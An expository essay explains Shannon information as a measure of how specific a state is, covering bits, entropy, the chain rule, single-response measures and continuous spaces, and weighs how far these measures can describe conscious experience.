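# Shannon information as a measure of how specific a state is, and its limits for describing conscious experience

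## What does it mean for a state to carry information?

Information theory is the branch of mathematics that measures information, in units called bits. The more alternatives a message rules out, the more bits of information it carries. The theory began with Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) and was first applied to telegraphs and telephones. Philosophers and neuroscientists later applied the same measure to the conscious mind, which raises the question of whether we can learn anything about what an experience is like from a number of bits.

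An experience here is a conscious state, meaning that there is something it is like to be in it. David Chalmers's *The Conscious Mind* (1996) gives the taste of peppermint and a nagging itch as examples. Chalmers holds that nobody can define experience in more basic terms, so one can only point to examples and rely on readers having had experiences of their own. He also says that an amount of information measures "how specific a state is within an information space", where an information space is roughly the set of alternatives to which the state belongs. An experience of scarlet is, in an ordinary sense, more specific than an experience of some reddish colour or other, so it is reasonable to ask whether a measure of specificity applies to experiences. The answer depends on how the measure works, which is easiest to see with telegrams and playing cards, where nobody disputes the counting.

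### States and selections

A state space is the set of all states a system could be in, for a given way of telling states apart. A coin on a table has two states if we consider only which face is up, and many more if we also consider its temperature and position. A card drawn from an ordinary pack has 52 possible states if we read its face.

At any moment the system is in exactly one of its possible states. Information theorists call this the selection of a state, though no one has to choose it. The mathematics is the same whether a clerk chooses the next letter of a telegram or a shuffle determines the top card of a pack. A state carries information in the sense that, by being the actual state, it rules out all the others.

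### Hartley's count of alternatives

Twenty years before Shannon's paper, engineers working on telegraphy, telephony and early television had no common unit for comparing what their systems transmitted. Ralph Hartley, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, proposed one in *Transmission of Information* (1928). He wanted a measure based on "physical as contrasted with psychological considerations". Such a measure depends on which symbols a system can transmit and tell apart, regardless of what the people at either end take them to mean.

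In the central passage of his paper, reprinted in The Information Philosopher's *Ralph Hartley*, Hartley begins by complaining that information is "a very elastic term" in common use. He then explains that in any communication, the two parties share a stock of symbols. The sender selects one, which eliminates every other symbol the sender might have chosen. Further selections eliminate more, and the information becomes more precise. In the sentence "Apples are red", the first word eliminates other fruits and all other objects, the second directs attention to some property of apples, and the third eliminates the other colours. The sentence leaves the size of the apples open, but more words could specify it.

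The example is about meanings, but the measure Hartley drew from it depends only on the number of possibilities. Marianne Freiberger reconstructs the reasoning in *Information*, an introductory article in the mathematics magazine Plus. Someone who learns the result of one coin flip can rule out one other possibility. Ten flips have 2^10 = 1,024 possible outcomes, so someone who learns the whole sequence can rule out 1,023. In general, a string of n symbols from an alphabet of s symbols is one of s^n possible strings.

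Hartley considered using s^n itself as the amount of information but rejected it. On that measure, an eleventh coin flip would add 1,024 units while a third would add only 4, although each is one more flip of the same coin. The logarithm of s^n is n × log s, which rises by the same amount with every symbol. Given two modest requirements on the measure, only a logarithmic function works.

### Shannon and the exclusion of meaning

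Shannon kept the logarithm and explained more clearly why the measure excludes meaning. He described the fundamental problem of communication as reproducing at one point a message selected at another. Messages often have meaning, but he called their meaning "irrelevant to the engineering problem". The relevant fact is that the source selected the message from a set of possible messages.

Shannon leaves out meaning for a practical reason. The designers of a telephone exchange do not know what callers will say, so they have to build a system that works for every possible message. The number of possible messages therefore constrains the design, whichever one is eventually sent. Shannon claims only that an engineer can solve this problem without considering meaning, not that meaning is unreal or unimportant.

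One of Shannon's own illustrations is a line of random text from a 27-symbol alphabet, 26 letters and a space, in which every symbol is equally likely. The line begins with the letters XFOML. The string HELLO would be exactly as probable from this source, so both strings carry the same amount of information, about 23.8 bits, even though a reader of English understands only HELLO.

### The bit and the yes/no question

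Each state in a space of n equally likely states carries log2 n bits of information, where log2 n is the power to which 2 must be raised to get n. "Bit" is a contraction of "binary digit" that Shannon credits to the statistician J. W. Tukey. *The Transmission of Information* (Fano, 1949) defines the unit as a selection between two equally likely choices. A relay, an electrical switch with two stable positions, can store one bit. A second relay doubles the number of joint positions to four and so adds one bit, and N relays have 2^N positions and store N bits. A teletype machine with 32 equally likely symbols transmits five bits per symbol, because 2^5 = 32.

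In Shannon's theory, the formula log2 n requires equally likely states. When some states are more probable than others, they carry different amounts of information, and the theory has a more general formula for that case. log2 n can also be read without probabilities. *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information* (Kolmogorov, 1968) describes a "combinatorial" approach that counts the N values a variable can take and assigns the variable log2 N.

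The quantity log2 n is the number of yes/no questions it takes to find the state if each question splits the remaining possibilities in half. To find one teletype symbol among 32, one can ask whether it is among the first 16 on the list, then whether it is among the first 8 of the 16 that remain, and so on. Five questions are always enough, and no scheme does better on average.

When the number of equally likely states is not a power of two, identifying one takes slightly more yes-or-no questions on average than the formula gives. Suppose someone draws a card from a shuffled pack of 52 and a second person has to identify it. "Is it red?" halves the pack to 26 cards. If the answer is yes, "Is it a heart?" leaves 13. Thirteen cards do not split evenly, so the questioner sometimes needs three more questions and sometimes four. The best scheme averages 5.77 questions in all, while the formula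 gives log2 52 = 5.70. The difference comes from the uneven splits, and it shrinks if the questioner identifies several cards together. With one card from each of three packs there are 140,608 combinations, and the best scheme needs about 5.71 questions per card. Larger batches bring the average as close to 5.70 as one likes, but never below it. A fractional number of bits therefore has a definite meaning as the limit of the average number of questions per card.

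### Specificity

The first two answers in the card game do not identify a card, yet each carries information, because each narrows the field. If there were N equally likely possibilities and k of them remain, the amount of information gained is log2(N/k). For the pack of cards, N is 52:

| What one learns about the card | Cards that remain (k) | log2(52/k) |
|---|---|---|
| It is one of the pack | 52 | 0 bits |
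| It is not the queen of hearts | 51 | 0.03 bits |
| It is red | 26 | 1 bit |
| It is a heart | 13 | 2 bits |
| It is a queen | 4 | 3.70 bits |
| It is the queen of hearts | 1 | 5.70 bits |

In this sense, information measures specificity. The more possibilities a description excludes, the more specific it is and the more bits it carries. A description that fits every card carries none. The table also shows why "Is it the queen of hearts?" is a poor opening question. The usual answer, no, rules out only one card and yields about 0.03 bits.

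Henry Quastler, a physician who brought information theory into biology, also described information in terms of specificity. In his 1953 essay "The Measure of Specificity", excerpted at length on The Information Philosopher, Quastler warns that the theory's "information" has nothing to do with meaning. He lists fourteen activities to which it does relate, such as arranging, selecting and organizing, and argues that they all involve a "difference between general and specific" that a single measure can capture. A note by the chemist Henry Linschitz, on the same page, applies this measure to a crystal, which has no sender or receiver, only a set of possible arrangements, one of which is actual. In certain crystals each molecule can lie in either of two orientations, so fully specifying the orientations of N molecules takes N binary choices, or N bits.

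### The amount depends on the space

The 5.70 bits carried by the queen of hearts depend on the other 51 cards in the pack, so they are not a property of the card alone, as its mass is. In a piquet pack, which has 32 cards, the queen of hearts carries 5 bits. In a pack made up entirely of queens of hearts, it carries none, because drawing it rules out no other possibility. The figure also depends on which states the players distinguish. In a game where only colour counts, the card is in one of two states and carries 1 bit. If the players distinguish all 52 cards and can also always tell which way up each one lies, there are 104 states and the card carries 6.70 bits.

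Ashby (1956) states the general rule in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* that the information conveyed is "not an intrinsic property of the individual message". Ashby, a psychiatrist and early theorist of control systems, asks the reader to imagine two soldiers, prisoners in different enemy countries, whose wives each receive the message "I am well". The first country lets its prisoners choose among three reports on their health, while the second forwards only this phrase. If the three reports are equally likely and both wives were certain to receive a message, the same message gives the first wife log2 3 ≈ 1.58 bits and the second none.

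Something must therefore determine which differences count. For Ashby, this depends partly on the observer. He uses "variety" to mean the number of distinct elements in a set, or the base-2 logarithm of that number, and writes that "the observer and his powers of discrimination may have to be specified" (quoted in an online entry by EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne). Chalmers looks instead to causes and effects, borrowing the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's slogan that information is "a difference that makes a difference". A light switch can rest at any of countless positions, but the light is on from the top position to about a third of the way down, and off beyond that. The switch therefore has only two states that differ in their effect on the light, and if they are equally likely, each carries one bit.

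A compact disc is a larger example of the same thing. Two pressings of one recording have many microscopic differences, but the player's optical reader responds only to the pattern of pits and flat areas, so both discs are in the same state. Chalmers's criterion does not need an observer, but one has to specify a pathway of effects before counting an object's states, and different pathways can give different counts. A kitchen scale responds only to the disc's weight, so every recording puts the scale in the same state, and relative to the scale the disc carries no information about which recording it holds.

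Once the possible states and their probabilities are fixed, the number of bits follows by arithmetic, just as a speed has a definite value once we specify what it is relative to. The rules of a card game fix the possible states, but it is much less clear what fixes them for experiences. Someone who sees a red light might be in one of two possible states, light or darkness, or in one of a great many if every distinguishable shade and brightness counts as a separate state. The number of bits depends on which set of states is used.

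### Amounts, states and meanings

In everyday speech, "information" can refer to an amount, a state or a meaning, which are separate in Shannon's theory. Suppose two conspirators agree on a code in which each of the 52 cards in a pack stands for a different instruction, and all the instructions are equally likely. One of them receives the queen of hearts by post, which means "leave tonight". The state is the queen of hearts, as opposed to any other card, the meaning is the instruction to leave, and the amount of information is 5.70 bits. The seven of clubs would have been a different state with a different meaning, but the amount would have been the same. If the conspirators had agreed on another code, the queen of hearts would have meant something else while still carrying 5.70 bits.

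Warren Weaver, a mathematician who wrote an introduction to the theory for a wider public in Shannon and Weaver's *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1949), separated three problems along similar lines: how accurately symbols can be transmitted, how precisely they convey the desired meaning, and how effectively that meaning influences conduct. Shannon's mathematics addresses the first. It also doesn't measure truth, so a card that a conspirator posts by mistake still carries 5.70 bits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who defines semantic information as well-formed, meaningful and truthful data, and notes that the formal, entropy-based measures do not imply truthfulness.

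The difference between an amount of information and a state matters most for the study of experience, and Chalmers's proposal about consciousness concerns states. All 52 cards carry the same amount, so the amount alone cannot identify the card. Similarly, if an experience of red and an experience of green each belong to a space with the same number of equally likely states, they carry the same number of bits, however different they feel. Someone who knew only that an experience carried 5.70 bits could work out that it excluded 51 equally likely alternatives, but not whether it was of a colour or a smell.

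## When do the amounts carried by the parts add up to the whole?

A playing card has a suit and a rank, and a telegram has a first letter, a second letter and so on. Experiences seem to have parts too, since someone looking at a landscape sees something in every region of the visual field. If the amounts carried by the parts always added up to the amount carried by the whole, we could measure any complex state one element at a time. The amounts do add up for a card drawn from a full pack, because all the cards are equally likely and suit and rank are independent, meaning knowing one does not change the probabilities for the other. If either condition fails, the sum can differ from the amount carried by the whole.

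### Multiplying the alternatives

A message of ten binary digits has ten elements. Each element has its own subspace, the set of its possible values, which here are 0 and 1. Like ten coin flips, the message has 1,024 possible states, so it carries 10 bits, one for each digit.

If any of one element's m alternatives can occur with any of another's n, the two have m × n joint states, and log2(mn) = log2 m + log2 n. For a playing card, the 2 bits of the suit and the 3.70 bits of the rank add up to the 5.70 bits of the whole card. Shannon gave this additivity as one reason for choosing the logarithm, since people expect two punched cards to store twice as much as one.

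The amounts add up only if the elements can combine freely. Suppose a pack contains only the ace of spades, the king of hearts, the queen of diamonds and the jack of clubs. With four suits and four ranks, the suit and the rank each carry 2 bits, but the whole card also carries only 2 bits, not 4, because anyone who knows the suit already knows the rank.

### Why the measure has to be a logarithm

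Let f(n) be the amount carried by a state in a space of n equally likely states. If f(mn) = f(m) + f(n) for all whole numbers m and n, and f never decreases as n grows, then f must be a multiple of the logarithm. Paul Erdős proved this first, and Leinster's *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) gives a short proof by placing powers of one number between powers of another.

If f(2) is zero, then f is zero for every power of 2, and therefore for every number, since every number lies below some power of 2. Otherwise, we can choose the unit so that f(2) = 1, and this unit is the bit. A pack of cards has 13 ranks. Since 13 lies between 2^3 = 8 and 2^4 = 16, f(13) lies between 3 and 4. Higher powers of 13 narrow this range. For example, 13^10 is about 137.9 billion, which lies between 2^37 (about 137.4 billion) and 2^38 (about 274.9 billion). By additivity, f(13^10) is 10 × f(13), so 10 × f(13) lies between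 37 and 38, and f(13) lies between 3.7 and 3.8. The hundredth power puts it between 3.70 and 3.71.

The same steps work for any n. For every power r there is a whole number k such that 2^k ≤ n^r ≤ 2^(k+1), and therefore

k/r ≤ f(n) ≤ (k+1)/r.

The function log2 also satisfies both requirements, so log2 n lies in the same interval and differs from f(n) by at most 1/r. Since r can be as large as we like, f(n) = log2 n. Choosing another value for f(2) only changes the unit.

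Additivity alone does not determine f. *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) points out that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes, so one could assign any values to the primes and get the rest by addition. With f(2) = 1 and f(3) = 0.1, for example, a selection from nine alternatives would carry 0.2 bits, less than a selection from two. Requiring that f never decrease excludes such functions.

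### States that are not equally likely

Suppose a weather station sends one of four reports each morning: dry with probability 1/2, rain with probability 1/4, fog with probability 1/8 and snow with probability 1/8. Counting alternatives would give every report log2 4 = 2 bits, although snow is much less likely than dry weather. A single state of probability p carries -log2 p bits, called its surprisal, so the four reports carry 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits.

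*Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann, 2014) explains where the formula comes from. Learning an outcome of probability p narrows the possibilities to a fraction p of the original probability, so the amount gained should depend on 1/p. The probabilities of independent outcomes multiply, and taking the logarithm makes their amounts add. If n states are equally likely, each has probability 1/n and a surprisal of log2 n, so the figures for cards stay the same.

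Entropy is the average surprisal over all the states of a space, with each state weighted by its probability:

H = -Σ p log2 p.

For the weather station, the average surprisal is (1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/8 × 3) + (1/8 × 3) = 1.75 bits. This is also the average number of yes/no questions someone needs to identify the weather if they ask first about dry weather, then rain, then fog. Morse code similarly shortens messages by giving E, the most common English letter, the shortest symbol, a single dot. Shannon quotes frequencies of 12% for E and 2% for W, which give E a surprisal of about 3.1 bits and W about 5.6.

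A state's surprisal measures how specific that state is. Entropy is the average surprisal across a space, weighted by the probabilities of its states. The station's reports have an entropy of 1.75 bits, but no single report carries that amount.

### Shannon's conditions and the chain rule

Shannon listed three properties that a measure H of uncertainty about an outcome should have:

1. H changes continuously as the probabilities change.
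2. When all the outcomes are equally likely, H increases with their number.
3. If someone splits a choice into successive stages, H for the whole choice is the sum of the values for the stages, each weighted by the probability of reaching that stage.

Shannon's example of the third condition has outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. One can first choose between the 1/2 outcome and the other two together, which is an even choice with an entropy of 1 bit. Half the time a second choice remains, with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 and an entropy of 0.92 bits. The total is 1 + (1/2 × 0.92) = 1.46 bits, the same as the entropy of the three outcomes.

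Shannon proved that only -K Σ p log p has all three properties, where K is a positive constant that sets the unit. An example with six equally likely lottery tickets shows how the logarithm for equal probabilities leads to the formula for unequal ones. Let three tickets be red, two blue and one green, so that the colours have probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Choosing a ticket directly gives log2 6 = 2.58 bits. The same choice can be made in two stages, first a colour and then a ticket of that colour. The second stage gives log2 3 bits for red, 1 bit for blue and none for green, or 1.13 bits on average, so the choice of colour gives the remaining 1.46 bits. The same method works for any rational probabilities, and continuity extends the result to the rest.

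Shannon called this theorem "in no way necessary for the present theory". He thought the real justification of entropy lay in its consequences, such as how many binary digits an engineer needs to encode a message.

The third condition leads to the chain rule. For two variables X and Y,

H(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y|X),

where H(Y|X), the conditional entropy, is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. The chain rule holds whether or not X and Y are independent. If they are, knowing X leaves Y as uncertain as before, and the rule reduces to H(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y). Otherwise the joint entropy is smaller than the sum.

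### Parts that depend on each other

Neighbouring squares of a picture usually match. Suppose two neighbours are each white (0) or black (1), where 00 and 11 each have probability 0.45, and 01 and 10 each have probability 0.05. Each square by itself is white half the time and carries 1 bit, so the parts add up to 2 bits. The entropy of the pair is only 1.47 bits. By the chain rule, the first square contributes 1 bit and the second only 0.47, because the first predicts the second with 90% accuracy.

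The missing 0.53 bits are the mutual information between the squares, the average amount that the state of one tells about the state of the other:

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y).

For single states the error can go either way:

| State of the pair | Probability | Sum for the two squares | Surprisal of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 or 11 | 0.45 each | 2 bits | 1.15 bits |
| 01 or 10 | 0.05 each | 2 bits | 4.32 bits |

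Adding the parts' separate surprisals makes a matching pair look more specific than it is and a mismatched pair look much less specific. The correct calculation adds the surprisal of the first square to the surprisal of the second given the first, which gives 1 + 0.15 bits for 00 and 1 + 3.32 bits for 01. Shannon's inequality, that the joint entropy never exceeds the sum of the separate entropies, is therefore true of averages but need not hold for a single state.

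Mutual information also doesn't show whether neighbouring squares tend to match or differ. If they usually differed, with probability 0.45 for each mismatched pair and 0.05 for each matching pair, the mutual information would still be 0.53 bits. *On the symmetry of evidential support* (2026) shows that the direction of the dependence appears only in the values for individual pairs. When two binary variables depend on each other, the sum of the parts is too high for both matching pairs and too low for both mismatched pairs, or the reverse.

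Written English has the same kind of dependence on a larger scale. Shannon estimated that its structure over stretches of about eight letters makes it roughly 50% redundant, meaning that a writer freely chooses only about half of the text. In one test, he deleted letters from a passage to see whether a reader could restore them.

Checking the elements two at a time can miss a dependence among them. Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2025), in *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts*, use an example with two independent random binary digits and a third that is 1 exactly when the first two differ. Any two of the digits are independent and together carry 2 bits. The amounts carried by the three digits separately add up to 3 bits, but the whole carries only 2, because any two digits determine the third.

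### Information about something else

In all these cases, a state carries information by ruling out other states in its own space. Neuroscientists more often want to know how much information one variable, such as a neuron's response, carries about another, such as a stimulus. Even on average, the amounts carried by the parts can then add up to less than the whole as well as more.

Wibral and colleagues describe three imaginary visual neurons and four equally likely stimuli: a blank screen, a short bar in one place, a short bar in another, and a long bar that covers both places. Two of the neurons respond to a bar in the first place, and the third responds to a bar in the second. Each neuron narrows four stimuli to two and so carries 1 bit about the stimulus, but the three together carry only 2 bits because two of them always respond alike. They then add a downstream neuron that fires only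 when exactly one of the two places contains a bar. A neuron for either place alone carries no information about whether the downstream neuron fires, but a pair with one neuron for each place carries 1 bit. In *Symbols and synergy in a neural code*, Brenner, Strong and colleagues report a similar effect in a motion-sensitive neuron of the fly, where two electrical pulses close together in time carry far more than twice the information of a single pulse.

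The meaning of "the information in this one state" also becomes unclear. The surprisal of a response is unsuitable as a measure, because a rare response may be equally rare for every stimulus, in which case observing it doesn't help identify the stimulus. Mutual information measures how much responses reduce uncertainty about the stimulus, but only on average, and that average can be divided among the individual responses in several ways.

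DeWeese and Meister (1999), in *How to measure the information gained from one symbol*, compared two of them. Let S be the stimulus and r a particular response. Specific surprise measures how far r moves the probabilities of the stimuli:

specific surprise = Σ p(s|r) log2 [p(s|r) / p(s)], summed over the stimuli s.

Specific information measures how much r reduces the uncertainty about the stimulus:

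specific information = H(S) - H(S|r).

Averaged over all responses, both equal the mutual information, but for a single response they can differ widely. Suppose, for example, that 10% of patients have an illness and a test is right for 90% of those who have it and 90% of those who don't. After one positive result, the probability of illness is 50%. The doctor then repeats the test, and the errors of the two tests are independent.

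| Evidence | Probability of illness | Specific surprise | Specific information |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test positive | 10% → 50% | 0.74 bits | -0.53 bits |
| Second test positive, given the first | 50% → 90% | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Both results together | 10% → 90% | 2.54 bits | 0 bits |
| Second test negative, given the first | 50% → 10% | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Both results together | 10% → 10% | 0 bits | 0 bits |

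Specific information is negative for the first test because the doctor was fairly sure the patient was healthy and is now completely unsure. If the patient is ill, the result has still moved the doctor towards the truth. *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task* describes the same effect in how neurons code stimuli, where early evidence of an unusual stimulus raises the overall uncertainty while making the true stimulus more probable.

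Specific information is additive over successive observations, and DeWeese and Meister proved that no other measure is. In the table, the two amounts for either pair of results add up to 0 bits (-0.53 + 0.53). The second amount has to be calculated from what the doctor believes after the first test, as in the chain rule. Taken alone, a second positive result would also carry -0.53 bits, and adding the two amounts would give the wrong total.

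DeWeese and Meister proved that specific surprise is the only measure of its kind that is never negative, as Williams and Beer (2010) report in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*. However, it does not add up over successive observations. When the second test cancels the first, the doctor's beliefs change by 0.74 bits and then by 0.53 bits, but the total is 0 because they end where they started. Specific surprise does add up across questions. If one test result bears on both whether a patient is ill and how severely, its specific surprise about the two questions together is the sum of its specific surprise about the first and about the second given the first.

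Neither measure is simply the correct one. Specific information gives 0 bits to a pair of tests that moved a doctor from 90% confidence that a patient was healthy to 90% confidence that the patient was ill, because the doctor is as certain as before, though of the opposite conclusion. Bezzi (2018), in *Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus*, notes that any weighted average of the two measures also averages to the mutual information, so there are infinitely many candidate measures. He applies the two measures to a model of a place cell, a neuron that fires when a rat is in one location. On a track with six positions, the cell is silent at five and fires at a variable rate at the sixth. The sixth position is the most informative about the cell's activity by specific surprise, but it is the least informative by specific information because the firing rate there is hardest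 to predict.

The two measures agree whenever the alternatives are equally likely beforehand, as they are in the table when the probability of illness starts at 50%. Playing cards are also equally likely to be drawn, so learning that a card is a heart gives 2 bits on either measure.

A similar conflict arises when researchers divide the information that several sources carry about a target into redundant parts (which more than one source supplies), unique parts (which only one supplies), and synergistic parts (which sources supply only in combination). *Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known* (Gutknecht, 2026) proves that, for three or more sources, no such division can satisfy a natural chain rule for the redundant parts without allowing negative parts. In the counterexample, one source carries no information about the target but determines which of two other sources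 is a copy of the target and which is constant. Once that source is known, the other two share no information about the target, as the chain rule requires, but any division without negative parts must assign them some shared information.

### A visual field made of patches

Suppose we treat a visual field as 1,000 patches, each either light or dark, and assign one bit to each. The total of 1,000 bits is right for every pattern only if all 2^1000 patterns are equally likely. The field would then look like static on an untuned television, where the state of one patch doesn't help predict the next. In ordinary scenes it does help, because a patch of sky, for example, usually borders more sky.

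If the patches form a single row, and each matches the one before it with probability 0.9, whatever came earlier, the simple sum still gives every row 1,000 bits. The chain rule gives an entropy of 1 + (999 × 0.47), or about 470 bits, which is less than half the simple sum. An all-light row has a surprisal of only 153 bits, while a row that alternates between light and dark at every step has a surprisal of 3,320 bits.

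These figures depend on where the probabilities come from. For someone who had spent a lifetime looking at chessboards, the alternating row would be among the least surprising. The figures also depend on the division into patches with two states each, although real brightness varies continuously. We also have to assume that the visual field consists of elements whose states we can specify one by one. Integrated information theory (IIT), Giulio Tononi's theory that an experience is identical to a structure of causes and effects within a system, uses a measure that is not additive over separate elements. Someone who adds up bits patch by patch assumes that the experience of a whole scene contains nothing beyond the states of its patches and the probabilities that connect them.

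## How much information does a point in a continuous space carry?

A patch of a visual field can have any brightness from very dim to very bright, and loudness and warmth also seem to vary continuously. We cannot count the alternatives for such a quantity, because there is another value between any two. Chalmers says that the amount of information has to be defined "more subtly" for continuous spaces. Mathematicians have found several ways to define it, but each requires something besides the space itself, such as a source of noise or a tolerable level of error.

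### Halving the cells

Suppose someone marks a random point on a line one metre long. If we divide the line into two equal cells, learning which cell contains the mark gives 1 bit. With four equal cells it gives 2 bits, and each further halving of the cells adds one more. Specifying the exact position therefore takes infinitely many bits, as Shannon noted for any continuously variable quantity.

The surprisal formula gives the same answer. The probability that a random mark falls on one exact point is zero, and -log2 p grows without limit as p approaches zero. The midpoint rules out as many alternatives as any other point, so it carries just as much information, even though it is easier to describe than most.

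An infinite amount is no help in comparing spaces, because every continuous space gives it:

| Width of the cells | Line of 1 m | Line of 1/2 m | Square with sides of 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 m | 1 bit | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| 1/4 m | 2 bits | 1 bit | 4 bits |
| 1/1,024 m | 10 bits | 9 bits | 20 bits |
| Exact point | infinite | infinite | infinite |

If the cells have some width, a mark on the longer line carries one bit more than a mark on the shorter one, and a mark in the square carries twice as much information as a mark on the longer line. Both differences disappear for exact points, so if brightness is continuous, the exact brightness of one patch carries as much information as an entire visual scene.

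### Differential entropy

Shannon used a formula for continuous quantities that mathematicians now call differential entropy:

h = -∫ p(x) log2 p(x) dx.

Here p(x) is a probability density, the probability per unit of length near x, and the integral replaces the sum in the ordinary formula. If a mark is equally likely to fall anywhere on a line of length L, the density is 1/L and h = log2 L. The entropy is therefore 0 bits when L = 1 and -1 bit when L = 1/2.

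A negative amount seems absurd, since nobody can rule out fewer than zero alternatives. The grid explains it. If the cells have a small width w, the cell around x has a probability of about p(x) × w, and the average surprisal of the cells is about

h + log2(1/w).

When w is 1/1,024 m, the second term is 10 bits. The total is 0 + 10 = 10 bits for the longer line and -1 + 10 = 9 bits for the shorter one, as in the table. The second term is the same for both lines and grows without limit as the cells shrink. Differential entropy omits this term and so compares a spread only with a uniform spread over one unit of length. An entropy of -1 bit means that the spread is half as wide as the uniform one.

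The comparison depends on the unit. In centimetres, the longer line has a length of 100, so its entropy is log2 100 = 6.64 bits instead of 0, although the line and the mark are the same.

A change of unit adds the same amount to every differential entropy, so it never affects which of two quantities has more entropy, but other changes of scale can. Suppose one sound's intensity is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2 units, and another's is equally likely to be anywhere between 10 and 14. Their differential entropies are 0 and 2 bits. On the decibel scale, where equal steps correspond to equal ratios of intensity, the first range covers about 3 decibels and the second about 1.5. The entropies become 1.56 and 0.54 bits, so the first sound now has the higher entropy.

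Shannon wrote that entropy measures randomness absolutely in the discrete case, but that in the continuous case the measurement is "relative to the coordinate system". He still considered entropy just as important in the continuous case, because the quantities that engineers need, such as the capacity of a channel, are differences between two entropies. A change of coordinates alters both entropies by the same amount, so their difference stays the same.

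Differential entropy also keeps the chain rule, but -log2 p(x) can no longer be read as the number of yes/no questions needed to identify a single state, because it can be negative. For a point on the half-metre line, it is -1.

### A reference measure

The physicist Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, objected that the integral formula "is not the result of any derivation". Shannon's theorem about the three properties of entropy holds only for discrete probabilities. Jaynes therefore began with a set of discrete points and packed them ever more closely together. The points may be denser in some places than in others, and m(x) stands for their relative density in the limit. The entropy formula then becomes

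-∫ p(x) log2 [p(x) / m(x)] dx.

Since p and m are both densities, a change of scale multiplies them by the same factor and doesn't change their ratio. If m adds up to 1 over the whole space, the same formula without the minus sign gives the information gained in moving from the probabilities m to the probabilities p. Suppose m is uniform over the metre and we learn that the mark lies in a particular 25 cm stretch. Within that stretch, p is 4 and m is 1 if we measure in metres, or 0.04 and 0.01 if we measure in centimetres, so we gain log2 4 = 2 bits either way. This is the formula log2(N/k) from the card game, with lengths in place of numbers of cards. An exact point still carries infinitely many bits, because the length that remains is zero.

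The amount of information also depends on the weighting m. Suppose a sound has an intensity between 1 and 1,024 units and we learn that it is below 2. If equal stretches of intensity have equal weight, we gain log2 1,023, or about 10 bits. If equal ratios have equal weight, the range consists of ten doublings and we have learned which one contains the sound, so we gain log2 10, or about 3.32 bits.

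Jaynes looked for symmetries that would determine m. In one example, two observers want to estimate the rate at which a random event occurs, but their watches run at different speeds. If both are completely ignorant of the time scale, they are in the same state of knowledge and should assign probabilities of the same form. Only a density proportional to 1/rate meets this condition, and it gives equal weight to ranges whose endpoints have the same ratio. The argument depends on knowing that the speed of a watch makes no difference to the problem.

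### Noise and tolerated error

Noise can also make the amount finite. Suppose a sender transmits a voltage over a wire, and random noise changes it slightly on the way. The receiver cannot recover the exact voltage and so gains only a finite amount of information about it. If the signal and the noise are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the mutual information between the transmitted and the received voltage is

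½ log2(1 + S/N),

where S is the power of the signal and N the power of the noise. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 15, this is ½ log2 16 = 2 bits, as much as an error-free choice among four equally likely voltages. A signal with a bandwidth of W cycles per second needs 2W samples per second, so Shannon gives the capacity of such a channel as W log2(1 + S/N). A telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 cycles per second and a ratio of 15 could carry 12,000 bits per second.

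The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Differential entropy* notes that the formula for mutual information also holds for differential entropies. The effects of the unit cancel, but the result measures information about the transmitted voltage, not how specific the received voltage is.

Even if the wire has no noise, the receiver may not need the exact value. Rate-distortion theory, which also goes back to Shannon's 1948 paper, requires a measure of error and a tolerated average error. The amount of information is then the smallest mutual information with which any method of transmission can stay within that error. For a quantity that follows a normal distribution with variance Q, and a tolerated mean squared error D no larger than Q, the amount is

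½ log2(Q/D).

If temperatures at a weather station have a standard deviation of 8 degrees and a typical error of 2 degrees is acceptable, each independent reading requires ½ log2(64/4) = 2 bits. A typical error of 1 degree would require 3 bits. A typical error of 8 degrees would require none, because the station could report the average temperature every time.

### Resolution and dimension

Kolmogorov's ε-entropy, which he developed in the 1950s, requires no probabilities. It is the base-2 logarithm of the smallest number of points needed for every point in the space to lie within a chosen distance ε of at least one of them. On the metre line with ε = 1 cm, 50 points are enough, which gives log2 50 = 5.64 bits. With ε = 0.5 cm, it takes 100 points, or 6.64 bits. An appendix to Shannon's paper already contains almost the same count, but leaves out a small set of improbable points.

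Instead of choosing a resolution, one can measure how fast the count grows as the resolution improves. The Hungarian mathematician Alfréd Rényi defined the information dimension of a quantity as the limit of

H(w) / log2(1/w)

as w approaches zero, where H(w) is the entropy of the cells of width w. Each halving of the cells adds one bit for a line and two bits for a square, so their dimensions are 1 and 2. The dimension can also be a fraction. Suppose a lamp is off half the time and otherwise has a random brightness between 0 and 1. With 1,024 cells for brightness and a separate state for "off", the entropy is 1 + (½ × 10) = 6 bits. Each further halving adds half a bit, so the dimension is 1/2.

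Information dimension does not depend on a unit or a chosen resolution. It distinguishes a line from a square but not a long line from a short one, since both lines have a dimension of 1. It also requires some notion of which states are close together. Without one, the line and the square are the same size, because their points can be paired one to one.

### What could fix the amount for an experience?

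Suppose the loudnesses that a person can experience form a continuum. To choose a reference measure, we would need to know which ranges of loudness have equal weight. Intensity and decibels give different answers, and both are scales for sounds rather than for experiences of sounds. Jaynes's symmetry argument does not obviously help. It applies to changes like altering the speed of a watch, which doesn't affect the events being timed, but making every sound seem louder would change the experiences themselves.

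Noise is a more promising reason to think that experiences carry finite information. A brain's response to the same sound varies from one occasion to the next, so the mutual information between sounds and experiences is probably finite. But mutual information measures only how much information experiences carry about sounds. If the noise arises in the ear or the auditory nerve, each experience could still be an exact point on a continuum, even if it is an unreliable guide to the sound that caused it.

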